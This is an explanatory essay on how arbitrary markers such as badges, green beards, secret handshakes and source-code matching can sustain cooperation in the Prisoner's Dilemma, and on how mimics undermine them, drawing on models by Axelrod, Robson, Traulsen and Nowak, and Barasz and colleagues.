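# Markers, norms and shibboleths in the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma: when arbitrary signs sustain cooperation

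## The repeated Prisoner's Dilemma, markers and the cheat who copies the marker

In the study of cooperation, a marker is an observable trait that has no payoff of its own but that others can base their behaviour on. Much of the literature calls it a "tag". A colour, an accent, a style of dress or a fixed sequence of opening moves in a game can all be markers. If the individuals who help others share a marker, they can recognise one another and help only one another, and cooperation can then survive among strangers who have no other reason for trust. But an arbitrary trait is often easy to copy, and a mimic, who displays the cooperators' marker but helps nobody, receives their help anyway.

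Most research on this problem uses the Prisoner's Dilemma, a two-player game in which each player gains by refusing to help, but both do worse if both refuse than if both help.

### The game

In the Prisoner's Dilemma, each player chooses to cooperate or defect without knowing the other's choice. The political scientist Robert Axelrod ran two computer tournaments of the game around 1980, using payoffs that Rapoport, Seale and Colman (2015) call the conventional values in *Is Tit-for-Tat the Answer?*. The table compares these payoffs with those of the donation game, a simpler Prisoner's Dilemma in which helping costs the helper c and gives the partner a larger amount b.

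| First player | Second player | Conventional payoff to first player | Donation game | Donation game, b = 3 and c = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cooperates | Cooperates | 3 | b − c | 2 |
| Cooperates | Defects | 0 | −c | −1 |
| Defects | Cooperates | 5 | b | 3 |
| Defects | Defects | 1 | 0 | 0 |

Defection earns 5 instead of 3 against a cooperator and 1 instead of 0 against a defector. It therefore gives the higher payoff whatever the other player does, and two players who both see this get 1 each when they could have had 3. Any game with T > R > P > S has this structure, where T is the payoff to a lone defector, R to mutual cooperation, P to mutual defection and S to a lone cooperator. *On Six Advances in Cooperation Theory* (Axelrod, 2000) adds the usual second condition, R > (S + T)/2, which stops two players from doing better than mutual cooperation by taking turns exploiting each other.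 In the donation game, defecting always raises a player's payoff by exactly c, which keeps the algebra short.

Evolutionary models replace reasoning players with selection. Each individual carries a strategy and plays the others. Strategies that earn more become more common, and occasionally a mutation, an error in copying, introduces a different one. Strategies can spread by genetic transmission, in which offspring inherit them from their parents, or by cultural transmission, in which individuals learn them by imitation or teaching. A trait that spreads culturally is called a meme. The Cultural Evolution Society's *Unit 4*, a teaching script by the modeller Paul Smaldino, points out that simple models give the same results whether successful individuals have more children or attract more imitators.

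That equivalence weakens when people learn from several sources. In *Non-vertical cultural transmission, assortment and the evolution of cooperation*, Cohen, Lewin-Epstein and colleagues (2021) distinguish vertical transmission, from parent to child, from oblique transmission, from other adults of the parents' generation to the young, and horizontal transmission, between members of one generation. People who have no children can still spread a trait horizontally. Traits also need not be passed on together, since a person may learn an accent from neighbours and a habit of helping from a parent.

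In a large population whose members meet at random, none of this keeps cooperation from dying out, because in the donation game defectors earn c more than cooperators whatever the proportion of each.

### Two hundred rounds with the same partner

Repeating the Prisoner's Dilemma changes the players' incentives, because the same pair plays many times and each player can respond to what the other has done. Tit-for-tat, the best-known strategy, cooperates in the first round and then copies the partner's previous move. Always-defect defects in every round.

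In a 200-round match in Axelrod's first tournament, two tit-for-tat players cooperate throughout and score 600 each, while two always-defect players score 200 each. When the two types meet, tit-for-tat loses the first round 0 to 5 and then defects as well. Both players get 1 point in each of the remaining 199 rounds, so tit-for-tat finishes with 199 points and the defector with 204. The defector scores five points more than its opponent, but 396 fewer than it would have scored by cooperating throughout.

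In a population of tit-for-tat players, a newcomer does far better to play tit-for-tat (600) than to defect (204), while in a population of defectors the newcomer does slightly better to defect (200 against 199). Repetition has therefore made cooperation a norm, a shared rule of behaviour that is worth following when enough others follow it. With random meetings and only these two strategies, tit-for-tat scores higher than defection once more than one player in 397 uses it. This threshold rises to one in three when each pairing lasts three rounds, and with two rounds tit-for-tat never scores higher. Some advance sign of the partner's type would help most in short encounters.

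Tit-for-tat won both of Axelrod's tournaments, the first against 13 other entries and a program that moved at random, and the second in a field of 63. Its reputation as the best general strategy has held up less well. Rapoport and colleagues took the scores from the first tournament and divided the 15 programs into three groups in all 756,756 possible ways, with the group winners going on to a final. Tit-for-tat won 11.0 per cent of these contests, and another program won 30.0 per cent. The eight programs that never defect first still did well under this format, together taking 99.7 per cent of the wins. *Properties of Winning Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma Strategies* (2020) notes that the 2004 anniversary tournament, with 233 entries, was won by a strategy that relied on a team rather than on reciprocity.

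### Assortment

Cooperation can also pay without any repetition, provided that cooperators meet each other more often than chance would bring them together. The name for this excess is assortment. Let r be the probability that a cooperator's partner is a cooperator minus the probability that a defector's partner is one; *Eco-Evolutionary Feedback and the Invasion of Cooperation in Prisoner's Dilemma Games* defines it in these terms. A cooperator always pays c and receives b whenever the partner cooperates. A defector receives b whenever the partner cooperates and pays nothing. Subtract one average from the other and the cooperator's advantage is rb − c. Cooperation spreads if

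rb > c.

With b = 3 and c = 1, r must exceed one third for cooperation to spread. Suppose half the population cooperates. If r is 0.4, cooperators meet cooperators 70 per cent of the time and defectors meet them 30 per cent of the time, so cooperators average 1.1 and defectors 0.9. If r is 0.2, the averages are 0.8 and 1.2, and defectors spread. With the conventional payoffs for a single round, the required r rises from one third when cooperators are rare to one half when nearly everyone cooperates.

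The biologist W. D. Hamilton first gave the rule in this form for help between relatives, with r as the chance that the recipient carries the same gene by descent. The algebra also holds without kinship, for any process that sorts cooperators together. Cohen and colleagues found that learning can be such a process. In their model, people sometimes copy the person they have just played. If α is the probability that the partner in the game is also the person copied, and cooperation and defection are both passed on with the same probability T, cooperation spreads when c < b × αT/(1 − T). When the benefit is three times the cost and α is one half, T has to exceed 0.4.

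Assortment also has more familiar sources. Offspring who settle near their parents have relatives for neighbours, and individuals may choose their partners. In *Positive and negative selective assortment*, Izquierdo, Izquierdo and Hauert (2025) model players who look at k candidates and pick one who uses their own strategy, if there is one. When a fifth of the population cooperates and k is 5, a cooperator finds another cooperator about 67 per cent of the time, compared with 20 per cent under random matching. For large k, the model reaches a stable state in which most players cooperate, but never one in which all do, because a lone defector among cooperators can only meet cooperators and so earns more than they do.

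The model makes two generous assumptions. The first is that defectors seek out other defectors, though a defector with any choice would avoid them. The second is that players can see each other's strategies, or at least "some reliable and highly correlated proxy". Strategies are rarely visible, so the model usually depends on the proxy.

### Markers

A marker is such a proxy, and its value comes only from its link with behaviour. *The evolution of cooperation under imperfect phenotypic recognition* (2026) notes that the tag in most models has no fitness value of its own. A marker does not have to bring cooperators together physically. If cooperators help bearers of their marker and defect against everyone else, a pattern known as parochial cooperation, most of their help goes to other cooperators even when players meet at random.

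Markers come in two forms. A displayed marker, such as a colour, badge or accent, is apparent before play begins. Players can read it without using any moves, and it works even if they meet only once.

An opening code is a marker made of moves. Each player begins with a fixed sequence and treats a partner who plays the same sequence as one of its own kind. Programs in computer contests use such codes, and in some cases simulated evolution produced them without a designer. An opening code needs a repeated game, and a player loses points by using it. Two programs that open with defect, cooperate, defect and then cooperate for the remaining 197 rounds score 596 each, while two tit-for-tat players score 600 each. The loss is larger against outsiders. If the same program meets tit-for-tat, does not see its code returned and defects from then on, it scores 207, when it could have scored 600 by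 cooperating throughout.

A marker can also serve as a test. In *Judges 12:5-6* the men of Gilead hold the fords of the Jordan after a battle and order each fugitive who denies being an Ephraimite to say "Shibboleth". The Ephraimites know which group they need to pass for and have every reason to try, but their speech lacks the opening sound. They say "Sibboleth", and the Gileadites kill them, 42,000 in the King James Version. The word "shibboleth" now means a marker that outsiders rarely get right.

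### The mimic

Most markers are easier to fake than that. Suppose a large population plays the donation game with b = 3 and c = 1, and its members meet at random. Thirty per cent wear a green badge and help anyone else who wears one; the other 70 per cent wear no badge and help nobody. Badge-wearers meet each other in 30 per cent of their encounters and gain 2 each time, so they average 0.6 per encounter, while the others earn nothing. With the badge, cooperators do better than defectors even in single encounters between strangers.

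If some of the defectors, making up 20 per cent of the population, put on the badge, these mimics receive help in 30 per cent of their encounters and never give any, so they average 0.9. The honest badge-wearers receive the same 0.9 but now help in half of their encounters, so their average drops to 0.4. If the mimics grow to 60 per cent of the population, the honest wearers average zero, the same as defectors without a badge. One badge-wearer in three is then a cooperator, so the threshold share of cooperators among badge-wearers is c/b, as in the assortment rule. Throughout, mimics earn more than the cooperators they imitate. If nothing else intervenes, selection favours mimics until the badge predicts nothing. The formal theory of signals covers when and how fast this happens.

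In a repeated game, the damage a mimic does depends on what the marker's bearers do after they recognise each other. Suppose a mimic learns the opening code from the example above and defects from the fourth round on. It scores 990 against a program that cooperates unconditionally with anyone who plays the code. Against one that plays tit-for-tat after the code, it scores 206, less than it would have scored by cooperating. Players who can withdraw their trust are much less exposed to mimics than players who must stake it on a single encounter.

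A marker supports cooperation only as long as something keeps it tied to cooperative behaviour. Biologists call the tendency of two traits to be inherited together linkage, and cultural traits can be linked too if people copy them as a package. A single gene may produce both the marker and the helping. The marker may also be hard to copy, as the pronunciation of "shibboleth" was at the Jordan. In some models the cooperators never secure their marker and stay ahead of the mimics only by switching to new ones. A marker that shows which norm a person follows is less open to mimicry from the start, because someone who signals the wrong norm may also lose by it.

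### Proofs, simulations, experiments and the field

Which of these mechanisms works, and where, depends partly on logic and partly on how people and animals behave, so no single method can answer the question fully. A theorem is certain and holds for every value of its parameters. Axelrod shows, for example, that a player facing tit-for-tat can do no better than to play tit-for-tat if w, the weight of each round relative to the one before, exceeds the larger of (T − R)/(T − P) and (T − R)/(R − S). With the conventional payoffs, that threshold is two thirds. A simulation would have to be run again for every new set of payoffs, and could still miss the combination that matters.

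Yet proofs quickly become intractable when many agents interact and mutation keeps adding new strategies, as is usual in work on markers. They can also mislead anyone looking for advice on how to play. Grim trigger, which cooperates until its partner first defects and then defects for good, can provably sustain cooperation under the least favourable conditions in which any strategy can. In Axelrod's tournaments it came seventh of 14 and then 52nd of 62, last among the 39 entries in the second tournament that never defected first. The proof is valid, but the other programs could not know the threat in advance, and a single exploratory defection ruined the rest of the game for both sides.

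Neither method can show whether people treat an arbitrary badge as a reason for trust. Experimenters can find out, because they can hand out badges at random and fix the payoffs, so any difference in how people treat the wearers comes from the badge. But they can rarely wait for a marker to evolve or for mimics to discover it. Outside the laboratory, accents and recognition genes have had that time, and some have attracted cheats. An accent, however, comes with an upbringing, relatives and often a reputation, so an observer has to work out how much of the cooperation is due to the accent.

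## Theory: a signal that cooperators share, and the defectors who learn to send it

In the badge example, 30 per cent of the population already wore the badge. *Efficiency in Evolutionary Games* (Robson, 1990) showed how a marker could spread from a handful of mutants in a population that had never cooperated. The mutants send a signal that does not lower their payoff, cooperate with anyone else who sends it, and treat everybody else exactly as the residents treat one another. Robson called this a secret handshake.

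### The handshake and its mimics

Suppose everyone in a large, randomly mixing population defects in the donation game, with b = 3 and c = 1, until a share x of them adopts the handshake. A signaller meets another signaller in a fraction x of its encounters and earns 2 each time. In all other encounters both sides defect and earn nothing. Signallers therefore average 2x per encounter, and the silent defectors average 0.

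Signallers earn more than the residents however small their share x of the population, because they never help outsiders and so lose nothing by being rare. Tit-for-tat players need a minimum share to make up for their losses to outsiders. The signallers' advantage is tiny at first. It is 0.02 per encounter when they are one in a hundred and 0.2 when they are one in ten. A lone mutant has nobody to cooperate with and earns what the residents earn, so chance decides whether its line survives.

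Mimics can appear here too, as they did among the badge-wearers. A rare mimic averages 3x, while the players it imitates average 2x. The table gives the payoffs when mimics make up a share m of the population.

| Player | Meets honest signaller | Meets mimic | Meets silent defector | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Honest signaller | 2 | −1 | 0 | 2x − m |
| Mimic | 3 | 0 | 0 | 3x |
| Silent defector | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

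The mimics' lead over the honest signallers is 3x − (2x − m), or x + m, because a mimic saves the cost c, here 1, whenever it meets somebody with the signal. The lead doesn't depend on the benefit b, so making help more valuable speeds up the handshake's spread without shrinking the lead. As with the badges, the honest signallers fall behind silent defectors once they are fewer than a third of those who signal, and they eventually vanish. Everyone then defects again, although many still send the signal.

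Robson accepted that in the one-shot Prisoner's Dilemma a shared signal can bring a population to cooperation only "temporarily but not permanently". His main claim concerned games with several evolutionarily stable strategies, which no rare mutant can displace once nearly everyone uses them. Take a game where two players earn 2 each if both choose A, 1 each if both choose B, and nothing if they choose differently. Ordinary mutants cannot shift a population that has settled on B. Handshake mutants, who play A with each other and B with the rest, average 1 + x when they make up a share x of the population, and they take over. A mimic who sends the signal and then plays B gets nothing from the signallers, averages 1 − x and dies out. The signal stays reliable in this game because nobody gains by sending it falsely.

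The repeated Prisoner's Dilemma resembles that game, since tit-for-tat and constant defection can each persist once common. With Axelrod's payoffs and 200 rounds, signallers who play tit-for-tat among themselves and defect against the rest average 200 + 400x points, where x is their share of the population. A mimic who signals and then always defects averages 200 + 4x while it is rare. Robson concluded that the argument seemed to make cooperation in the repeated game "ultimately inevitable".

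That conclusion requires an unused signal and residents who do not respond to it in a way that harms the mutants. Heller and Mohlin (2020), in *Coevolution of deception and preferences*, trace both conditions to work by Wärneryd and Schlag in the early 1990s. If residents already use every message, mutants have no private one left. Residents may also respond to an unfamiliar message in a way that gives the mutants a lower payoff than residents get. Residents who already defect in a one-shot Prisoner's Dilemma have no harsher reply, so only the shortage of messages matters there. Theorists have since tried to restore the result, for example by lowering the payoffs of players who use complicated strategies. In Heller and Mohlin's own model, where players can deceive one another about their preferences, a stable outcome must still be efficient, but efficiency no longer guarantees stability.

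### Green beards

Biologists had the same argument a generation earlier. In 1964 Hamilton imagined a gene, or a tight cluster of genes, that gives its carrier a conspicuous trait, makes the carrier recognize other carriers by that trait, and makes it help them at its own expense. Richard Dawkins used a green beard as the example of such a trait in *The Selfish Gene* (1976), and biologists have called these genes green beards ever since.

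Gardner and West (2010), in *Greenbeards*, show that the idea needs no principle beyond Hamilton's rule. Let p be the share of carriers. A carrier pays c only when it meets another carrier, so its average cost is pc, and the benefit pb goes only to individuals who have the gene. Relatedness at that gene is therefore 1 among those who receive help, even if they share no recent ancestor. The net effect is p(b − c), which is the same quantity as the signaller's 2x in the donation game above.

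A gene fares worse if it makes its carrier help everybody but only other carriers can benefit. The carrier bears the cost c in every encounter, so the gene gains only if pb > c, where p is the proportion of carriers in the population. With b = 3 and c = 1, selection works against it until more than a third of the population carries it. A green beard, like a handshake, can spread when rare because its carriers can withhold help from outsiders.

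Gardner and West trace the standard objection to Dawkins himself, John Maynard Smith and Alan Grafen, who all raised it between 1976 and 1984. The objection is that the three effects must stay together, and over enough generations something will separate them. Recombination reshuffles genes when they pass from parent to offspring. Genes that lie close together on a chromosome are rarely separated, but selection can act on even one "falsebeard", which has the beard but doesn't help. Even where a single gene has all three effects, a mutation may disable one of them. Gardner and West also consider a gene elsewhere in the genome that switches off the helping but not the beard. Selection favours this gene at every frequency, because its carriers receive the same help without giving any.

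How damaging this is depends on how easily the marker can be separated from the helping behavior. Biologists have since found green beards in nature, mostly in microbes, and Gardner and West suggest that falsebeards may have little opportunity to arise there because the link between gene and trait is simpler. They think green beards are unlikely to matter in humans. Human markers are easier to fake than genetic ones, because someone can learn an accent or buy a badge and, from the start, not help.

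### Cooperation in cycles

Robson's analysis and the falsebeard objection both end with the population defecting. *Cooperation, Secret Handshakes, and Imitation in the Prisoners' Dilemma* (Wiseman and Yilankaya, 1999) models what happens next. Mutants give up some payoff to send a signal before each round, and they condition their play on whether the opponent sends the same one. These mutants displace a population of defectors. Mimics, who send the signal but defect, then displace the mutants. Because the mimics defect, mutants with a different handshake can also invade them. Play cycles between cooperation and defection for as long as mutation supplies new signals.

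If signalling lowers the sender's payoff by 0.1 per encounter, signallers average 2x − 0.1 and do worse than silent defectors until they make up 5 per cent of the population, so they depend on chance for longer at the start. Mimics lose the same 0.1, so their lead over honest signallers doesn't change. After cooperation collapses, a mimic among mimics earns −0.1 and a silent defector earns 0, so selection removes the signal. The signal would last longer if sending it didn't lower payoffs.

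Wiseman and Yilankaya then asked how much of the time such a population cooperates as mutation becomes vanishingly rare. In their 1999 working paper, the answer is half the time on average. In the version published in 2001, it is the more modest "a positive fraction of the time". When mutations are rare, each takeover is short compared with the wait for the next one, so the population spends nearly all its time either cooperating, before a successful mimic appears, or defecting, before a new handshake catches on. If each wait lasts 1,000 generations on average, cooperation prevails half the time. Halving the mutation rate doubles both waits and leaves that fraction unchanged.

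This result would fail if escaping from defection required a rarer kind of mutation than falling back into it. If starting a handshake took two simultaneous mutations and starting a mimic took only one, periods of defection would grow much faster than periods of cooperation as mutation became rarer, and the fraction of time spent cooperating would shrink to zero. The result means that the two periods stay in proportion. Mimics still eventually exploit every handshake, and the result gives no reason to expect cooperation at any particular moment.

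For mutation rates above zero, Wiseman and Yilankaya used simulations, in which cooperation could last for long periods. Cooperation did best when the payoff to mutual cooperation was much higher than the payoff to mutual defection and a lone defector gained little. In some cases, though, raising the lone defector's payoff increased cooperation. This can happen when a population cycles between cooperation and defection, because a change that shortens the cooperative spells may shorten the defecting ones by more. Models of changing markers address how a population can keep finding new markers faster than mimics copy the old ones.

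### What a signal has to cost a mimic

In the donation game, a flat charge for sending the signal deters honest cooperators before it deters mimics, contrary to the common intuition that costly signals are honest. The signal brings a cooperator 2x and a mimic 3x, so cooperators stop sending it once the charge exceeds 2x, while mimics continue until it exceeds 3x.

A charge that falls more heavily on mimics can work. Let sending the signal cost a cooperator s and a mimic t in each encounter. A rare mimic then does worse than the honest signallers when 3x − t < 2x − s, or

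t − s > x.

When nearly everyone is an honest signaller, x is close to 1, and the mimic's signalling cost has to exceed the honest signaller's by more than c, the cost of the help that the mimic withholds. The honest signaller's cost s can be zero. A badge that people acquire once and wear for a hundred encounters would have to cost a mimic at least 100c more than it costs a cooperator, which is true of few badges.

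Biologists reached a similar view after long argument over the handicap principle, which proposes that signals stay honest because low-quality individuals cannot bear the burden of imitating high-quality ones. Abolhasani, Moghimi-Araghi and Salahshour (2026), in *The Co-evolution of Costly Signaling and Cooperation in Social Dilemmas*, summarise later theory as holding that honesty depends on what a signaller loses by cheating, or on other trade-offs it faces, rather than on honest signallers wasting resources.

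Their own simulations tested signals whose cost was the same for every agent. The 1,800 agents could choose among 100 signals, each with its own cost between 0 and 0.5, and met once per generation in a one-shot Prisoner's Dilemma with the conventional payoffs. Agents responded only to the signal their opponent sent. Cooperation stayed well above zero but never became the more common choice. In the most frequent kind of match, one player cooperated and the other defected, and mutual cooperation was comparatively rare. Costly signals did spread, but a signal's popularity followed its net payoff, and so the cooperation it was currently attracting, more closely than its cost. Successful signals drew exploiters and lost their value, and others replaced them.

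Mimics can be at a disadvantage even when the signal is no harder for them to produce than it is for cooperators. For the Ephraimites at the Jordan, the difficulty was in producing the signal, because they had not grown up pronouncing "Shibboleth" correctly. In a repeated game, the mimic loses out afterwards, when tit-for-tat players stop cooperating. Punishment could also put mimics at a disadvantage if somebody is willing to carry it out.

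### Mimics who escape punishment

Theories of strong reciprocity hold that people cooperate with cooperators and punish defectors, even when doing so leaves them worse off. Gardner and West regard some of these theories as disguised green-beard models. When a model makes cooperating and punishing a single inseparable trait, cooperation becomes a marker that reveals a punisher, and punishers can gain by harming those who don't cooperate. Such a model excludes falsebeards by assumption, since nobody in it can cooperate and leave the punishing to others.

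In a 2023 article in *Biology and Philosophy*, Goodman relaxed a different assumption, that defectors are always recognisable. In the simulation, 100 agents met in random pairs to play a Prisoner's Dilemma. Cooperators defected against defectors and punished them, losing 0.1 to inflict a loss of 0.4. When no defectors mimicked cooperators, cooperation rose to nearly 100 per cent and stayed there despite a high mutation rate.

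Goodman then gave each agent a score for mimicry and a score for sensitivity to it. A mimic defected when its mimicry was good enough to convince its partner that it was a cooperator, and otherwise it cooperated. Over 100,000 generations the median share of cooperative moves was 82 per cent, although agents that defected by default generally outnumbered those that cooperated by default. Goodman finally let some mimics become covert, so that their victims never learned of the defection and could not punish it. Covert mimics soon took over almost completely. By then nearly every agent defected by default, and the median share of cooperative moves had fallen to 60 per cent.

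Some theorists of cultural evolution argue that groups that punished free riders came to consist of people who genuinely prefer to cooperate. Goodman objects that people may cooperate only because they lack a safe opportunity to defect. In the simulations, the rate of cooperation can be high even with very few cooperators, because many defectors may lack that opportunity. Anyone who infers preferences from cooperative behaviour, in a model or in an economic experiment, must first rule out this explanation.

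The size of the effect depends on the model's assumptions. Goodman built in the rule that mimics cooperate when they would be caught, and this rule accounts for much of the cooperation that remains. The simulations also leave out reputation and choice of partner, either of which might eventually expose a covert mimic. Goodman expects some form of hidden defection to evolve even with those features included, but did not test this.

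### When the marker is the whole strategy

Every mimic so far has copied a signal without the behaviour that went with it. That is impossible if the marker is the behaviour itself. Computer programs can come close to having such a marker, since one program can read another's source code before it moves.

Several game theorists in the 1980s independently described a program that cooperates if and only if its opponent's code is identical to its own. Barasz, Christiano and colleagues (2014), in *Robust Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma*, call it CliqueBot. No program can defect against it and still receive cooperation, because a mimic would have to copy its code exactly and would then cooperate too. In a population of defecting programs, a share x of CliqueBots would average 2x, like Robson's signallers, but no mimic could then enter and earn 3x by exploiting them. Two CliqueBots are also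 in equilibrium when the game is played only once, because a player who submits any other program meets defection and earns at most 0 in the donation game, instead of 2. Game theorists call such a pair a program equilibrium.

A program that cooperates only with exact copies of itself is extremely intolerant. Critch (2016), in *Parametric Bounded Löb's Theorem and Robust Cooperation of Bounded Agents*, points out that such a program will defect against a copy of itself with one comment changed. Barasz and colleagues foresee a war between incompatible cliques whose members would all have been willing to cooperate with their own kind.

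Their alternative, FairBot, searches for a proof, in a standard formal system for arithmetic, that the other program will cooperate with it, and cooperates if it finds one. If that system proves only true statements, FairBot cannot be exploited. The outcome when two FairBots play each other is less obvious. Each cooperates only if it finds a proof that the other will, so mutual defection looks as consistent as mutual cooperation.

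Löb's theorem, a result in mathematical logic, implies that two FairBots will cooperate. The theorem states that if a formal system can prove "if P is provable, then P is true", it can also prove P. Let P be the statement that both FairBots cooperate. If P is provable, each program will find a proof that the other cooperates and will therefore cooperate, which makes P true. The system can prove this implication from the two programs' code, so by Löb's theorem it can prove P. Both searches therefore succeed, and both programs cooperate. The argument doesn't require the programs to be identical, so it also covers FairBots written in different programming languages.

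FairBot also cooperates with a program that always cooperates, which Barasz and colleagues consider a waste. Their PrudentBot cooperates only if it can also prove that its opponent would defect against a program that always defects. It cooperates with itself and with FairBot, and defects against the program that always cooperates. These programs are assumed to have unlimited time to search for proofs, a gap that Critch's work on bounded programs addresses. According to *Math for AI safety* (2026), a survey for mathematicians, Duclaux and colleagues have had a computer check the argument for cooperation through Löb's theorem.

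In practice, players rarely have complete access to each other's code. Oesterheld and colleagues (2022), in *Similarity-Based Cooperative Equilibrium*, ask how much cooperation can survive if each player sees only one number, a noisy measure of how different the two players' policies are. In their simplest example, each player picks a threshold and cooperates when the number is at or below it. The number is the gap between the two thresholds plus random noise between 0 and 1, drawn separately for each player. The payoffs are those of the donation game with b = 3 and c = 1, with one point added to each.

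If both thresholds are 1, both players always cooperate. If one player lowers its threshold by a small amount d to defect occasionally, the gap between the policies becomes d. That player now sees a number above its threshold, and so defects, with probability 2d, gaining 1 each time. But the gap also raises the numbers the opponent sees, so the opponent defects with probability d, and the first player loses 3 each time. The first player's expected payoff therefore changes by 2d − 3d = −d, so lowering the threshold leaves it worse off.

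Oesterheld and colleagues prove that, with a suitable measure of difference, this method can support any outcome that leaves each player better off than the worst its opponent could force on it. They also trained pairs of neural networks on a more complicated one-shot Prisoner's Dilemma. When each network learned the best reply to the other, the pairs generally ended in mutual defection. When they first trained each network to do well against copies of itself and against random opponents, 26 of 28 pairs settled on partial cooperation. The average score was −2.77, compared with −1 for full cooperation and −5 for mutual defection.

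The paper distinguishes this mechanism from cooperation based on markers, which also relies on similarity. A player's tag is not tied to its policy. If two players each choose a tag and a policy, both defect in every equilibrium, because either could keep its tag and stop cooperating. Cooperation with tags can last only in a population whose tags keep changing. A measure of the policies themselves, by contrast, changes when a player stops cooperating.

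Oesterheld and colleagues also distinguish their mechanism from green beards. A green-beard gene gains whenever a carrier benefits, so it favours helping even a carrier who cannot return the help. Players in their model have no stake in each other's success and would not help in that situation. They cooperate only because their own choice affects the reading that the other player sees. That reading must be trustworthy, whether it comes from a mediator or from evidence that both policies share a code base, because a player who could fake a low number would be another mimic.

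## Theory: how new markers and local interaction keep cooperation alive

A mimic has to copy a specific marker, so it threatens only the cooperators who use that marker. Cooperators who begin to help one another under a different marker are safe until a defector copies it. Several models build on this fact, but they differ on how often new markers have to appear and whether cooperators also need to live near one another.

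### From red to blue

Suppose everyone in a population wears red and helps anyone else who wears red, with b = 3 and c = 1 as before. Each earns 2 per encounter. A mutant that wears red but helps nobody earns 3, so its descendants take over, and then everyone earns 0. Later, a mutant appears that wears blue and helps only wearers of blue. Like the first users of a secret handshake, blue cooperators need luck to survive while they are rare, and then spread because they help only one another. Once blue is common, a mutant that wears blue but helps nobody can take over in the same way.

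A lone blue cooperator that appears while red cooperation is intact earns 0 and everyone around it earns 2, so selection removes it. Cooperators in this model therefore cannot change markers as a precaution, and a new marker spreads only after cooperation based on the old one has collapsed.

Traulsen and Nowak (2007), in *Chromodynamics of Cooperation in Finite Populations*, simulated the cycle with 50 individuals, b = 1 and c = 0.5. They allowed defectors of every colour, which the earlier tolerance model of Riolo, Cohen and Axelrod left out. At each step, one random individual compared its payoff with another's and copied the other with a probability that rose with the other's payoff advantage. In the run they show, red mimics took over after about 1,200 steps, or 24 per individual. Defection then lasted until about step 4,500, when blue cooperation took hold, and blue mimics ended that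 cooperation at about step 6,000.

### How fast new markers have to come

Traulsen and Nowak also worked out when such a population spends more time cooperating than defecting. In their model, anyone can meet anyone, there are K possible markers, and cooperators help only those who share their marker. Mutation is so rare that each mutant either takes over or dies out before the next one appears, so the population is nearly always uniform. Mutations that change only behaviour occur at rate u, and those that change both behaviour and marker occur at rate v.

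A mutant with no advantage takes over a population of N with probability 1/N. Under weak selection, where payoffs only slightly influence who copies whom, selection raises or lowers that probability in proportion to the amounts in the table.

| Population | Mutant | Mutation rate | Effect of selection | With b = 3, c = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Red cooperators | Red defector | u | +3c | +3 |
| Red cooperators | Blue defector | v | −2(b − c) | −4 |
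| Red defectors | Red cooperator | u | −3c | −3 |
| Red defectors | Blue cooperator | v | +(b − c) | +2 |

Cooperators are the more common type over time if selection helps their takeovers more than it helps the defectors', that is, if v(b − c) − 3uc > 3uc − 2v(b − c). This simplifies to

b/c > 1 + 2u/v.

Mutations at rate u turn red cooperators into red defectors, and mutations at rate v turn red defectors into blue cooperators. If help gives the recipient three times what the helper gives up, cooperators do better than defectors when v is larger than u.

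The ratio u/v depends on how marker and behaviour pass from one individual to the next. In one of Traulsen and Nowak's examples, a single genetic "bit" sets the behaviour and L other bits set the marker. A red defector needs two simultaneous mutations to become a blue cooperator, while a red cooperator needs only one to become a mimic. With ten marker bits, which allow 1,024 markers, and a mutation rate of one in a thousand per bit, b/c must exceed about 201. The same difficulty threatened Wiseman and Yilankaya's result, in which cooperation lasts a fixed share of the time only if the mutations that end defection are no rarer than those that start it.

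The requirement is much lower if one gene affects both behaviour and marker. When n bits set the behaviour and L of them also affect the marker, the condition is b/c > (2n − L)/L. So b/c must exceed 3 if half of the behavioural bits are shared and 9 if a fifth are.

For culture, Traulsen and Nowak assume that a person who changes is equally likely to move to any other combination of marker and behaviour. Then v is K − 1 times u, and

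b/c > (K + 1)/(K − 1).

Two markers require b/c above 3, five require 1.5 and a hundred require 1.02. The argument is that a red defector who sees that red no longer brings any help might try again under blue, and that another might just as easily exploit the blue group. The thresholds depend largely on this assumption. If people stop helping more readily than they found new groups, u is larger relative to v and the requirement rises, however many colours are available.

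The condition also applies only to averages over time, and every spell of cooperation still ends. In a very large population, cooperation can fail altogether, because a few defectors of every colour survive indefinitely, leaving no marker free of mimics.

### Separate genes and close neighbours

A year earlier, *Altruism through beard chromodynamics* (Jansen and van Baalen, 2006) had examined the case that looks worst in that formula, with separate genes for the marker and the behaviour. In the population it modelled, however, individuals interacted locally and offspring tended to settle near their parents.

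The result contradicted the usual view of green beards, that the marker and the helping must be inherited together. When they always were, the population swung so violently between states that altruism disappeared. When their genes were only loosely linked, many beard colours coexisted and altruism persisted, even in populations whose local structure was too weak to sustain it without markers. In *Phenotype affinity mediated interactions can facilitate the evolution of cooperation*, Wu, Fu and Wang (2018) explain that loose linkage damps the oscillations, which preserves the diversity of colours and so raises cooperation.

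Loose linkage between colour and altruism produces mimics, since a red altruist can have red offspring that don't help. But it also moves altruism onto other colours, so altruists with uncommon markers keep appearing without a double mutation. Mimics spread in any colour that becomes common, and bearers of rarer colours then do better. When interaction is local, mimics can exploit only nearby cooperators and those elsewhere have time to spread, whereas in a mixed population mimics can exploit all the cooperators of their colour at once.

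The assortment rule, rb > c, shows how a marker can favour altruism beyond the effect of living close together. If r is 0.1 among neighbours in general, selection favours helping every neighbour only when b is more than ten times c. Two neighbours who share an uncommon colour probably have a recent common ancestor, so they are more likely to share the altruistic gene. If r is 0.5 among neighbours of the same colour, selection favours helping only them once b is more than twice c. Both thresholds ignore competition between neighbours for space, which can cancel some of the gain. Altruism in Jansen and van Baalen's model is therefore partly help for kin, whom altruists use the marker to identify.

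In their model, more frequent separation of marker and behaviour can help cooperation, whereas in Traulsen and Nowak's it only hurts. Traulsen and Nowak concluded that cooperation needs spatial structure when separate genes control marker and behaviour. *Symmetry-based reciprocity*, which classifies marker models, likewise states that cooperation "cannot generally evolve unless the population is highly structured" when the marker does not itself encode cooperation. Both statements need qualifying, because a population without spatial structure can also sustain cooperation if its markers change often enough.

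### Markers that drift

*Evolution of Cooperation by phenotypic similarity* (Antal, Ohtsuki and colleagues, 2008) models a population in which everyone meets everyone, and marker and behaviour mutate independently. The marker is a whole number. An offspring's number is one higher than its parent's with probability v, one lower with probability v, and otherwise the same. The offspring copies its parent's behaviour, except that with probability u it takes up a random one. Cooperators help only those with the same number as their own.

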